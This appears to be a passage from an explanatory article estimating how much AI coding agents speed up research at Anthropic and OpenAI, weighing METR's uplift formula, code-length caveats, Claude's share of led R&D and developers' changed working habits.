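The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of little use on its own, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise.

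The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa keeps at 50% while acknowledging substantial uncertainty about it. The basic formula, 8^β, gives an uplift of 1.87 if coding took 30% of researchers' time, 2 if it took a third, and 4.3 if it took 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

Kwa also drops the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. If it helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's overall estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

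Kwa gives three reasons the true figure could be below two. AI may use more lines than a person would for the same function. People may produce barely useful code, such as code for a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, because it now takes so little effort. And researchers may spend more time coding than is good for their research, perhaps because it has become more fun.

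There is some evidence that AI makes code longer. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa argues that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. To account for that rise, newer models would have to write far wordier code than those of late 2025.

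Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of two was plausible but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on one number, when "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code, for which the basic formula gives an uplift of roughly 1.6.

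Rush's objection is convincing because modest values for two of Kwa's own caveats are enough to overturn the conclusion. An uplift of two is therefore plausible but not established. Both estimates are still far below eight, though even 1.6 would be a large gain for a research company.

AI development also speeds up less than its researchers do, because it depends on computing power too. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt under which an uplift of 2.83 would make research and development as a whole only 1.77 times as fast.

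### Writing the code and leading the research

Anthropic's public statements in August 2026 were consistent with this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's merged code, but that Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its risk report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from the report's figures that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

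Anthropic's September figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, measures who directs the work. It covers August and uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Reuters does not explain what Claude must do to lead a piece of work. It does report that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it, so leading falls somewhere between taking part and working alone.

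Claude was writing most of Anthropic's merged code (over 80% in May) and leading about a quarter of its research and development. These figures are compatible because they are shares of different things. If a person chooses the question, designs the experiment and interprets the result while Claude writes all the code, the AI share of the code is 100% even though Claude doesn't lead the project.

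Reuters reports that the figure was only 1% in March, although Anthropic had already put the share of its code written with Claude Code's assistance at 70–90% in January. A company can evidently have a very high AI share while people lead nearly all of its research. The figure then rose to 26% in five months, and the AI share of merged code could hardly have shown this rise because it was already so high.

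METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, published in November, bases its main estimate on models' test scores, not the amount of code. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

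METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of this acceleration. This 80% describes only the increase in speed, so it is a different measure from Anthropic's AI share. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without that contribution would have been about 1.2.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But the estimate of 1.9 is at least a direct attempt to measure progress. OpenAI similarly describes data on how much code its researchers produce as easy to gather but hard to relate to research progress.

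### What a share near 100% does show

If agents write nearly all of a company's merged code, its engineers have almost stopped typing code, whether or not their output has changed. They must now spend their time on other work, such as describing tasks, checking results and deciding what to build.

This argument is much stronger for 99% than for 80%. Suppose an engineer who uses agents for everything merges eight times as many lines as one who types everything. The company reaches an AI share of 80% when only a third of its engineers have switched to agents, so most might still be working as they always have. It reaches 99% when about 93% have switched.

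Other evidence shows that the way people work has changed where they use agents heavily. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at the company's public prices. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

OpenAI's research organization also used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By that count, agents would account for 76% of all hours worked, but an hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's work. People still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

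Developers outside the AI companies have changed their habits too. METR started a second productivity experiment in August 2025 and again asked developers to do some of their tasks without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Some participants ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

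The researchers concluded that the experiment no longer gave a reliable estimate of AI's effect on productivity. It will understate the gain if the developers who gain most from AI are the ones who refuse to work without it. The developers' refusals clearly showed that working methods had changed, but the effect of that change on output became harder to measure.

An AI share also becomes less useful as it approaches 100%. If agents write 9 lines for every human line, the share is 90%. If they write 99, it is 99%, so an elevenfold increase in the agents' code raises the share by only nine points. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures. This could still show whether people spend their days choosing experiments or correcting agents' mistakes after the AI share has levelled off.
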